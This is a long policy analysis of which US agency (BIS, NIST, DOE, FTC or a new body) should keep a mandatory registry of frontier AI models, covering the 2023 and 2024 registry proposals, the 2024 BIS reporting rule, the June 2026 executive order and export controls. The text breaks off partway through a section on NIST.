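# Which US agency should hold a mandatory registry of frontier AI models

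## What a frontier model registry is and who has been proposed to hold it

A frontier model registry is a government record of the most capable general-purpose AI models, or of the companies that build them. Those companies must register and keep their entries current. Most US proposals cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Governments also keep registries of many other risky or valuable things. In the United States, medical device makers register with the Food and Drug Administration, pesticide companies register their products with the Environmental Protection Agency, and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens enroll in the Federal Select Agent Program, which inspects them and runs background checks on key staff.

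As of early December 2026, there is no federal AI registry. The government came closest in October 2023, when President Biden ordered developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report to the Commerce Department. In 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, proposed a rule to make those reports quarterly, but President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. The most developed plan since then is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill under which large developers would register with a new Commerce official. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

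People who want a registry agree on much of what it should contain but far less on who should keep it, and some have never said who should.

### What developers would file, and when

The idea of a frontier model registry in its present form dates from July 2023, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) complained in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* that officials knew only what AI companies chose to disclose. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, was then also a policy adviser to OpenAI; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, ran the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; Tim O'Reilly founded a technology publishing company. They proposed that developers of models that passed a threshold set just above GPT-4 describe to the government each model's size, training methods, training data and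 known capabilities. The developer would keep the model itself and the data files. Inadequate or deceptive filings would bring substantial penalties, starting with removal from the registry.

Removal from the registry would hurt a developer because the three also wanted to make it unlawful to deploy or use an unregistered model. The ban would cover buyers as well as sellers, so a company shopping for an AI service would ask the developer for evidence of registration.

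They also expected a registry to expose those who evade it, since most people who comply mean no harm. This is the weakest part of the proposal, because a registry lists only those who filed. To spot an evader, the keeper would need another way of learning that the model exists, and the 2023 text does not include one.

The fullest design came a year later. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, worked with Cuéllar and O'Reilly, and Hadfield was one of the four authors. Under their plan a developer would file:

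- its legal name, address and contacts, including one for emergencies
- the number of parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts) and the computing power it used in training and afterwards
- the amount, type and origin of the training data
- a high-level description of the model's architecture, the hardware behind it and the security around it
- what the model does, and whether any of its components are open to the public
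- the results of any safety or capability tests the company had run
- how the company monitors the model after release

Nearly everything on the list is information a competent developer already has. McKernon and colleagues would have required developers to report the tests they had run, but not to run any particular test.

McKernon and colleagues judged that the tests of dangerous capabilities available in 2024 were too poor to serve as a legal threshold, so they instead used measures of scale that tend to track capability. A model would have to be registered if it used at least 10^26 operations in training, was trained on at least 10^14 tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads text), or had at least 10^12 parameters active while running. The threshold drops to 10^23 operations for models that specialize in a dangerous field or demonstrably make work in one easier. That lower figure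 came from Biden's order, which applied it to models trained mainly on biological sequence data. McKernon and colleagues extended it to nuclear and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication. They also warned that better algorithms would keep increasing the capability that the same computing power can produce, so someone would have to keep revising the numbers.

They would have required registration before public release and no earlier. A filing made during development gives officials more time but worse information, since the developer does not yet know what the model can do, and companies train many models they never release. After registering, the developer would confirm or update its entry twice a year. They thought the quarterly schedule BIS had in mind would put constant pressure on companies for little gain, and that a yearly one would leave entries out of date. They also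 wanted to spare companies from refiling for every small variant. The GPT-3 name alone covers at least fifty models. A developer could therefore register a family of models and file in full only when a new version exceeded the family's previous maximum in size, computing power or data by some margin, such as 20 percent.

They conceded that a model can do harm before release, if its developer loses control of it in testing or someone steals it, and that governments should eventually have visibility into how models are developed. This is a large concession, because under their proposal a company that builds a very capable model and uses it only in-house would never have to register it.

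Under both proposals, only government officials could read the filings. McKernon and colleagues would add a public search page that confirms only whether a given model is on the register. Hadfield and colleagues contrast their proposal with the draft EU AI Act of 2023, which would have put details of such models in a public database. Hadfield later explained the reason for the secrecy in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026). She wants the state to be able to see and identify what companies are building, which she calls "legibility", a term she takes from the political scientist James Scott. She treats informing the public as a separate aim and would leave it to other laws.

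All of these texts describe a register of models. The FRONTIER Act would instead set up a register of developers, in which a company lists its names, addresses, major owners and contact people but nothing about its models. Almost any agency could keep a register of developers, because it holds few secrets and takes little skill to run. An official who hears of an accident could use it to find out whom to call, but not how many models above the threshold exist or what went into them. A register of models can include that information, but its keeper has to understand the entries and guard them against theft. Very few agencies could do that for a file on the architecture, security arrangements and dangerous-capability tests of every leading model in the country.

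### Registration and licensing

Registration requires a developer to file information, while licensing requires it to get permission first. McKernon and colleagues place mandatory standards between the two. These are rules about how to do something, which a regulator may enforce only after the product is on sale. They wanted a registry without standards or licences. They argued that licensing works where regulators understand the risks and remedies, as they do with medicine or drug manufacture. In their view, AI testing had not reached that stage in 2024, and a licensing office would have slowed releases while enforcing rules whose effects nobody understood. Hadfield and colleagues were more open to introducing licences later, for instance for models that manage the power grid, and saw registration as the groundwork.

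In practice, the ban on using unregistered models blurs the line between registration and licensing. Hadfield points out that if every commercial buyer must check a model's registration, the government can quickly halt the model's deployment by suspending its registration. Her example is a developer that discloses a dangerous capability its competitors have not yet tested for. For suspension to work, buyers might need a technical way to check a model's status each time they call it. An agency with this power holds something close to a licensing power, because it can take a model off the market even though the developer could start without permission. Hadfield's condition for suspension is "significant enough risks", which leaves the registry's keeper a lot of discretion.

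Registration is harder to set up than its advocates tend to imply. Cuéllar, who helped write the 2023 proposal, also co-wrote an article that casts doubt on parts of it, *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024). The article examines whether governments could feasibly run disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing schemes, and finds a serious mismatch in each. Stanford HAI's summary for policymakers, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, gives the case against licensing. Licensing needs a dedicated agency and clear criteria, which would take months if not years to establish, and it could burden small companies and strengthen a handful of large ones. The summary adds that many of these concerns apply to registration too.

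### Who the proposals would put in charge

Hadfield and colleagues suggested that the registry could start in a secure office inside an agency with related duties. Their candidates were the Commerce Department, which handles technology standards and export controls; the Department of Energy (DOE), which they credited with monitoring AI safety and advising on technology safety in federal purchasing; and the Department of Homeland Security, which is responsible for critical infrastructure. They justified each choice briefly and did not rank them. They also thought existing law on export controls and sensitive information might allow the registry to start without new legislation. Biden's order, which lasted about fifteen months, tested a version of that idea.

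McKernon and colleagues were writing for national governments in general and recommended only that the registry sit "within a governmental agency". They were firmer that it should be national, because a city or state would struggle to fine developers and police their customers, and that the government should run it with as little outsourcing as possible. As warnings against outsourcing, they cited regulators' reliance on credit-rating firms before the 2008 financial crisis and the Federal Aviation Administration's practice of letting aircraft makers certify parts of their own work, which investigators connected with Boeing's failures. They said running the registry in-house would also teach the government about AI.

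Three years after the first proposal, Hadfield still leaves open which agency should keep the registry. She defines registration as a requirement that a person or product be known to "a government agency of some kind". She cares more about what the office would become. Its staff should build expertise from the filings, and ideally the registry would be the "seed crystal" for whatever agencies the evidence later shows to be necessary. If she is right, the first choice of keeper matters more than it would for an ordinary filing system, because the expertise, and perhaps the later regulator, would develop there.

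On April 16, 2024, four senators (Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed, and Angus King, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats) wrote to the leaders of the Senate's AI working group to propose a framework (Office of Senator Jack Reed, 2024). The framework dealt only with the extreme risk that AI could help someone develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or intended for use in one of those fields.

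The framework combined registration with licensing. A developer would notify an oversight body before it began training a covered model, far earlier than McKernon and colleagues proposed. It would then need a licence to release the model. Licences would be tiered by risk, allowing open release of a low-risk model but perhaps limiting a riskier one to vetted customers. Companies that sell or rent out very large amounts of computing power would have to report big purchases and vet their customers. This requirement would fill the gap in the 2023 proposal, because officials could compare sellers' reports with developers' notices and look for companies that bought the computing power but filed nothing.

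The senators offered four possible homes for this oversight body.

An interagency committee could be modeled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a Treasury-led group of departments that reviews foreign investments for security risks. Such a committee would draw on specialists across the government and keep their departments in touch with one another.

The Commerce Department could use two bodies it already has, BIS and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is its measurement and standards laboratory.

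DOE knows high-performance computing, oversees the national laboratories, and has long experience with restricted data and classified information.

A new agency would suit risks that do not fit neatly within the jurisdiction of any existing one.

The senators wanted the body, wherever it was housed, to have skilled AI scientists and engineers, along with weapons and security specialists borrowed from other agencies if necessary. The reasons for choosing Commerce or DOE are what those departments already know and own, and the reason for creating a new agency is that no agency has the whole job today. None of these reasons concerns the power to make companies file or to punish them for refusing, which the senators assumed Congress would provide.

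Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran, Angus King and Maggie Hassan introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which would set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office within Commerce, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Hassan's office. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a mandatory testing program inside the Department of Energy, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, write rules on what developers must tell the public about training data and algorithms. Such public disclosure is very different from a confidential file. The campaign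 group ControlAI wants an independent regulator outside Commerce, built from the AI Safety Institute, the government's model-testing unit.

That leaves six serious candidates: BIS, NIST, DOE, the FTC, a new office inside Commerce, and a new agency. The senators did not take up Homeland Security. A committee modeled on CFIUS would still need one department to keep its files, as the Treasury does for CFIUS, so it is better understood as a way for the candidates to work together than as a seventh candidate.

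### What the keeper has to do

The registry holder's technical work is to set the threshold, reset it as algorithms improve, and check what companies file. Checking filings is harder than setting the threshold. McKernon and colleagues noticed that their own rule for grouping models into families would tempt developers to put unrelated models into one family and file less, and only someone who understands the models would catch that. So the first question about a candidate is whether it has technical expertise or could realistically hire it.

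The agency that holds the registry also needs the power to compel companies to file and to punish those that do not. Otherwise the registry will list only the companies that would have cooperated anyway. The current federal arrangement is voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 set up a framework under which AI companies may share models with federal evaluators, and according to a Hoover Institution paper, the order explicitly bars reading it as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance.

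A registry could reveal where the computing hardware is, who has access to a model, how its developer built it, and which dangerous capabilities it turned out to have, all of which foreign intelligence services would want to know. The most important filings would also be of little use to a reader who knows nothing about weapons, and much of that knowledge is classified. Fit with national security work therefore means that the agency can both protect the files and use them.

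The last test is resistance to regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. The agency holding a registry faces this risk from the start because it gets most of its information from the registered companies, recruits from the same small pool of engineers, and makes judgement calls about thresholds that are worth a great deal of money to those companies. This test can conflict with the test of expertise, since hiring people from AI companies improves an agency's expertise but also strengthens its ties to those companies.

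An agency's place in the government affects how well it meets several of these tests. The President appoints the secretary of an executive department such as Commerce or Energy, with the Senate's consent, and can dismiss the secretary at any time, so a new President can change the department's course quickly. An independent commission such as the FTC has several members who serve fixed, staggered terms. Congress allowed the President to dismiss FTC commissioners only for cause, though Presidents have challenged such protection in court. Either kind of agency needs a statute to keep the registry, because an agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. A President can direct an agency to use powers it already holds, as Biden did in 2023, but the next President can reverse the instruction. The agency also needs funding, and the Constitution bars the government from spending Treasury funds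 that Congress has not appropriated, so Congress can create a registry in one bill and withhold its funding in the next.

### An example developer

A hypothetical company makes the candidates easier to compare. Over three years it has earned $60 million in revenue and spent $2 billion on AI. It trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, then files nothing for 100 days. Its finances would put it among the companies required to register under the FRONTIER Act, which sets the thresholds at more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months.

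Whether a company breaks the rules by training a frontier model without giving notice depends on the registry's design. Under the senators' 2024 framework, it would be in violation from the day training began, and whoever sold it the computing power may already have reported the sale. Under the plan of McKernon and colleagues, it would not have to report the model until it offered it to the public, and it could use the model internally without ever reporting it.

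If the company does release the model, McKernon and colleagues would fine it either a fixed sum per day or a percentage of annual turnover. They set no rate, but they compare the fine to the 4 percent maximum in the EU's data protection law. If the $60 million came in evenly, annual turnover is $20 million and the fine at that rate is at most $800,000, or 0.04 percent of what the company spent on AI. Turnover is therefore a poor basis for a fine meant to deter a young AI company. The ban on using unregistered models would cost the company far more because it would lose its customers, but only if the agency in charge also has some power over those customers.

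## The Bureau of Industry and Security and the national security route

BIS has come closer than any other US agency to running a registry of frontier models. In January 2024 it sent a compulsory survey to the companies it believed were building them, and that September it proposed to make such reporting a standing requirement. The bureau is much better known for export controls, but its authority over AI developers came from its work surveying American industries to find out whether they can supply the armed forces.

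### A 1950 law applied to AI

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, told the Commerce Secretary to require reports from two groups. Companies developing "dual-use foundation models", or planning to, had to report their training plans, who held the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), how they protected those weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Anyone who acquired, built or owned a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

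The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, the Act began with seven powers, and in 1953 Congress let four of them lapse, including those to requisition property and to fix prices and wages. Under the remaining powers, the President can require suppliers to fill government orders first, pay companies to expand production, and demand information.

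The Act gives the President broad power to demand information, as BIS explained in its proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024). To administer the Act, the President may require reports and records, issue subpoenas, inspect premises and take sworn testimony. This power expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. A 2012 order delegated it to the Commerce Department, which delegated it to BIS.

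BIS then had to explain why a study of the defense industry should cover AI developers. It pointed out that makers of aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software already build AI into their products. Frontier models could improve those products, so the government needs to know how many American companies can make such models and whether to encourage more. It also needs to know how developers test and protect their models, because defense contractors cannot rely on a model that behaves unpredictably or that an enemy can disable. Finally, it needs to know which dangerous capabilities developers have found, because foreign adversaries and non-state groups might use the models.

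Most of this reasoning treats the government as a customer checking on its suppliers. Only the argument about hostile use is close to what registry advocates had in mind, and it is the hardest to fit within the Act. BIS wanted test results on biological weapons and self-replication partly so that officials could decide whether to invest in the defense industry, which is an indirect reason to collect them. In BIS's favor, the Act's definition of national defense does include homeland security.

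### What companies would have reported

The duty to report would have applied to any training run of more than 10^26 operations and to any cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second whose machines were joined by links faster than 300 gigabits per second. A cluster at that threshold, running at its peak, would finish a 10^26 run in a million seconds, or just under twelve days. Real clusters run well below their peak, so the run would take some weeks. The cluster threshold would therefore have covered anyone who owned enough hardware to produce a covered model in a fraction of a year. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024), a law firm's briefing, notes that BIS had raised the networking figure from the 100 gigabits in Biden's order, a change that would have left out some clusters with slower links. BIS planned a separate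 survey for models trained mainly on biological data, which had a lower threshold of 10^23 operations.

The rule would have bound American citizens and permanent residents, organizations formed under US law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. It did not exempt universities or non-profits.

Reports were due on April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15, and each had to list every covered training run and cluster purchase the company planned over the following six months. The initial notice could be short, but BIS would reply with detailed questions. The company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to fix an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to any follow-up, though it could ask for more time on follow-ups. Once a company had reported something, it had to write in every quarter until it had gone seven quarters in a row with nothing to report.

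This schedule closes the largest gap in the plan by McKernon and colleagues, which would have let a company build a very capable model for its own use without ever registering it. BIS would have heard about the same model up to six months before training began. The cluster reports also offered some protection against evasion, because officials could ask the owner of an enormous cluster with no declared training run how it was using the hardware. This check is weaker when a developer rents its computing power, because the rule would have required the cloud company to report the cluster but not to name the customers who trained on it.

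BIS listed topics its questions must address instead of writing a fixed form. The topics were training activities, weights, red-team results, and anything else that bears on safety or national security, and BIS left itself free to add more. If it understood the technology, it could have kept its questions current without a new rulemaking each time. Otherwise, it would have asked the wrong questions and collected answers to them within 30 days.

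The Defense Production Act forbids the government to publish what companies file, unless the President finds that keeping it secret would harm the national defense. Filings are therefore protected as business secrets, a lower standard than classification. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it. Companies would have sent their first notices by email.

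BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies were over the thresholds, and that the new reports would take them a combined 5,000 hours a year. If there were 15 companies, each would spend about 333 hours, or two months of one employee's time. All or virtually all the models in use in September 2024 fell below the training threshold, so at first the register would have held mostly plans and computing clusters.

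The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) still objected to the burden, telling BIS that nothing justified quarterly reports and asking for annual ones. By contrast, *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, a comment from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommended a voluntary channel through which company staff and outside parties could report too. The staff channel matters more to a registry than the frequency of reports, because if a company decides not to file, some of its engineers will still know about the training run.

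### What became of the rule

Comments on the proposed rule closed on October 11, 2024. A month later, AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as unfinished. President Trump revoked Biden's order within hours of taking office in January 2025, and BIS never issued a final version of the rule. BIS compelled information from AI developers only through the January 2024 survey. Boak (2024) reported the start of that survey for the Associated Press in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*.

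The revocation removed the instruction to collect the information but did not change the statute. BIS still surveys industry. In November 2026, the bureau and the Department of War announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers on what holds back 3D printing in the defense industry, according to Newsroom America. A President who wanted a registry of frontier models could order BIS to send AI companies a questionnaire in the same way.

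The Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it, which Congress has done at least 53 times since 1950, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. A few sections have no expiry date, but the list of them in the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) does not include the information-gathering section that BIS used. In December 2025 Congress moved the expiry date to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), also from the Congressional Research Service, describes a House bill that would add five more years.

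Congress sometimes misses the deadline to renew the Act, which lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991 and again for some weeks in the autumn of 2025. If a registry rested on the Act alone, a lapse would suspend the duty to file, and a developer could schedule a large training run for that period.

### Penalties and the example developer

BIS would have had strong powers to collect information, but the penalties for failing to report would have been weak. Mayer Brown put the maximum at a fine of $10,000 or a year in prison.

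Under the BIS rule, the example developer would have broken the law by filing nothing for 100 days, because reporting dates are never more than 92 days apart. It should also have announced the training run in advance, on whichever reporting date fell in the six months before training. The maximum fine is $10,000, or 0.0005 percent of the $2 billion the company spent on AI. Even the fine modeled on EU data protection law, $800,000 for this company, is 80 times larger.

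The threat of prison is more serious because it falls on individuals, but a prosecutor would have to bring a criminal case over a missing form. BIS's better tool is the subpoena, which it could use to demand the missing information, but only if it already knows about the company and its training run.

Export controls have far more force. In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5, the Commerce Department issued a directive barring foreign nationals from using them. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reported that the department acted after officials found ways around the models' safeguards. Anthropic responded by taking both models offline, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). The company complained that the directive did not specify the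 security concern, and said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. The department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a review, ending an 18-day episode (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

For a company like the example developer, 18 days without a product would hurt much more than $10,000. BIS supported the department's action, so if it also kept the registry, the same bureau would receive a developer's list of dangerous capabilities and help cut off the developer's customers. Mayer Brown had warned clients in 2024 that the reports might lead to further licensing controls on AI. Advocates of a strong registry may well like this combination, but it also gives developers a reason to describe dangerous capabilities in the mildest terms, or to look less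 hard for them, because the rule asked for the results of tests a company had run and did not require it to run any.

### Expertise and workload

Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, presented the proposed rule as more of what the bureau already did. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), he cited its "long history" of surveying the defense industry. That experience suits a registry, because BIS knows how to write a compulsory questionnaire, follow up on late answers and protect trade secrets.

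The bureau also knows chips and computing clusters. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from an organization that places technical experts in federal offices, describes the bureau's AI work as historically about hardware, such as chips and the equipment for making them. With that background, the bureau can judge whether a company's declared computing power is plausible, but it is much less able to judge a red-team report on biological weapons.

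Under the 2024 rule, BIS would have read developers' test results, but the rule did not provide for the bureau to test models. The government's main testers work elsewhere in the Commerce Department, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the most experienced weapons scientists work in the Energy Department's classified laboratories. BIS could draw on both, but its own role would then be limited to collecting forms and enforcing deadlines.

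Housing the registry at BIS would also add it to an export control program that keeps changing direction. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have imposed the first export controls on model weights and a worldwide licensing requirement for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025). BIS stopped enforcing the rule while the administration worked on a replacement. In March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew its planned new rule on AI chips, leaving it without a settled replacement ten months after it scrapped the old rule. Freifeld (2026), reporting for Reuters, quoted a former official who attributed the withdrawal to disagreement inside the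 administration.

The registry would cover perhaps 15 companies, a small job compared with export licensing. But it would need AI specialists, who are the hardest staff to hire, to write the tailored questions and understand the answers every quarter. BIS estimated the hours companies would spend on reporting, but not the hours its own staff would need. If Congress or the President gave BIS the registry without new staff, the same few specialists would have to do both jobs, and the registry could be neglected because only export licensing has applicants pressing for decisions.

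### The executive order of June 2026

For sixteen months after Trump revoked Biden's order, the administration left frontier models largely alone. Then Anthropic developed Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software vulnerabilities, and the White House began to consider reviewing models before release. Kevin Hassett, the President's chief economic adviser, wanted AI companies to prove models safe first, "just like an FDA drug" (Goldman, 2026, *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*). The administration did not go that far. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, Trump rejected a draft order on May 21, hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks objected. He signed a revised version on June 2.

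The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, also concerns the most capable models, but unlike Biden's order, it sets no threshold in computing operations. It gave three agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for a model's cyber capabilities: the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects signals intelligence and protects military networks; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks. A model that scores above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides this after consulting CISA, the President's science adviser, the Department of War and the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy from the White House.

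The same three agencies were to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a company can ask the government whether a model under development counts as covered. If the model is covered, the company can let the government examine it for up to 30 days before giving it to other "trusted partners", which the company and the government choose together. The rejected draft had allowed 90 days, and BGR notes that some in the industry wanted 14.

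The order gives BIS no task. The Commerce Department takes part through NIST, which the three lead agencies must consult. BGR noted that the draft gave this role to the director of NIST, while the signed order gives it to the Commerce Secretary, acting through that director. The Secretary could presumably bring in BIS informally, since the lead agencies may coordinate with others "as appropriate". Horizon points out that a companion memorandum on AI in national security gives BIS no task either. Yet ten days after the order, Commerce, with BIS's support, used export controls against Anthropic's models, the first compulsory action against a frontier model.

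The order does not create a registry. It does not authorize mandatory licensing or mention compulsory registration. The example developer could train its model and ignore the framework for 100 days without breaking any rule. It might not know whether the framework covered its model, because the benchmark is classified and the company would have to ask. The NSA gets a list of only those models whose developers came forward.

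The NSA wants access to all AI models, according to its deputy director, who did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, August 2026). *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an alert from the law firm Ropes & Gray, argues that the order is voluntary in form but creates a lasting system, with a classified benchmark at the NSA and a review window before release. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance who now works at BGR, reported that the industry still feared a voluntary system would later become mandatory. If a later Congress wanted a compulsory registry, the NSA would already have staff and benchmarks in place, while BIS would have a two-year-old draft.

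### The case for a national security registry

One argument for treating a registry as a national security tool is that foreign spies would want to read the filings. Agencies that handle secrets every day are better prepared to protect those filings, and they can check company reports against American intelligence. Horizon describes the NSA as having one of the government's deepest benches of technical cyber talent.

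Another argument for BIS is that it already has the legal power. Hadfield and colleagues hoped in 2023 that a registry could start without a new statute, and BIS came close to showing that it could. Biden signed his order on October 30, 2023, and companies had a compulsory survey on January 26, 2024, much faster than any bill in Congress has moved.

Both parties have also adopted the national security framing. Four senators (two Republicans, a Democrat and an independent) built their 2024 proposal around weapons risks. The Biden administration justified its rule on national defense grounds. The Trump administration dismissed the Biden reporting requirement as one of his most "radical practices", but later returned to the subject out of concern about cyber threats. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill on frontier models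 that would require large developers to disclose capabilities and report safety incidents. Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026) describes it as the most comprehensive bipartisan framework so far.

This agreement is more about the danger than the remedy. Trump revoked the compulsory version and replaced it with a voluntary one, and Akin Gump reports that both Democrats and Republicans have objected to the Obernolte and Trahan draft. A mandatory registry still lacks the bipartisan support that framing it as a national security measure was meant to bring.

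### The case against

Critics of the 2026 order complain most about secrecy. In early August the White House announced that the framework was complete but would not disclose its contents (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day Axios reported that only participating companies would see the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that members of Congress had attacked the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc". By early September federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the matter, and *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported sharp criticism from the advocacy group Protect Democracy. The framework was still unpublished on September 10 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing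 AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), explains why secrecy could make the results worse as well as less popular. The NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and no outside experts can catch a mistake. Liu would keep the benchmark classified but add independent assessors from federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centers already have defense contracts and secure facilities, and they take no money from the developers they would assess. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. Liu accepts that the extra step would take time and money.

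Supporters of a confidential registry, such as Hadfield, consider secrecy part of the design. The BIS rule shows that the filings can be secret while the rules are public. BIS published its thresholds, deadlines, legal reasoning and burden estimates, and asked the public to criticize them. Anyone could work out whether a company had to report, which nobody outside the NSA framework can do today. A national security agency can therefore run a registry under public rules if it is required to.

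The objection that the purpose is too narrow is harder to answer. The benchmark in the 2026 order measures only cyber capabilities. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* adds that, judging by leaks, the framework misses many of the core concerns about AI safety. BIS's rule was broader, since it asked about biological weapons, attempts to influence events, and self-replication. Neither covers fraud, discrimination or harm to children, and under the Defense Production Act neither could easily do so, because BIS may ask only for what it needs to administer a law about defense. Other agencies could reasonably gather that information under other laws, but developers would then file twice, and the agency with the best technical file would have no duty to use it for consumers.

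Others worry about how a government might use the power. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (2026), Turner Loesel, an analyst at the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, points to China. China made platforms register their algorithms in 2022 and extended the requirement to public generative AI services in 2023. Regulators then began to withhold approval until a model satisfied them politically, which turned registration into licensing. Loesel fears that an American administration could first demand guardrails against cyberattacks and later ask a company to explain why its model disagrees with federal policy. He would keep testing at CAISI and keep it voluntary. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Goldman that evaluations could become "another political tool" for the administration.

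Loesel's argument applies most directly to review before release, which the White House was then considering. An agency that only records information in a registry has no approval to withhold, and a one-party state is a weak guide to what American courts would allow. But Commerce halted two Anthropic models in June without a registry. Export law already provides the leverage Loesel fears, and a registry at BIS would help the officials who use it identify which models to target.

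The last objection is to the Defense Production Act itself. Grabow argues in *The Defense Production Act* (2026), a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, that administrations of both parties have stretched the meaning of national defense until the Act became a general tool for intervening in the economy. Recent uses support his argument. In October 2026 the administration was directing money under the Act to energy projects that Republicans favored, including a pipeline to carry natural gas from Pennsylvania to New York (Roll Call, *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects*, 2026). Earlier that year the Act came up in a dispute over the military's use of AI, when the Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum (Grantham-Philips, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, 2026). A company that has faced such an ultimatum has reason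 to be careful about what it tells the government under the same law.

BIS would reply that gathering information is the mildest thing the Act allows, and that the text explicitly authorizes industry studies. This argument is good for a survey like the one in January 2024, but weaker for a quarterly reporting duty with no end date, which looks more like regulation than a study. BIS never had to defend such a duty in court because it never finished the rule.

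Congress could give BIS its own registry statute, with a purpose broader than defense, no expiry date and fines large enough to deter violations. But BIS's main advantage over the other candidates is that it can start a registry without a new law. If Congress has to pass one anyway, it could give the same powers to any agency, and the case for BIS would depend on its knowledge of AI models, which is its weakest area.

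## NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The people in the Commerce Department who know most about AI models work at CAISI, a small unit of NIST. CAISI tests frontier models but needs permission from the companies that build them. In 2026 members of Congress drafted three bills that would give CAISI or NIST a larger role in overseeing those companies, but only one includes a registry.

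### What NIST can and cannot do

NIST measures things and writes standards. Its list of recent work includes a search for new materials and an AI model that picks safe escape routes from a burning building. Companies follow its standards because they are useful or because a customer or another agency asks for them. NIST has no general power to make a company file anything or to fine one that refuses.

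NIST does have experience keeping a technical record, since it runs the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of software flaws. AI systems now find such flaws so quickly that the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by the Virginia Democrat Mark Warner, would order NIST to plan a reform of the database. A registry of the 15 or so companies that BIS expected would be tiny by comparison. Secrecy would be a harder change for NIST, because anyone may read the vulnerability database, but only a few officials should read a developer's security arrangements.

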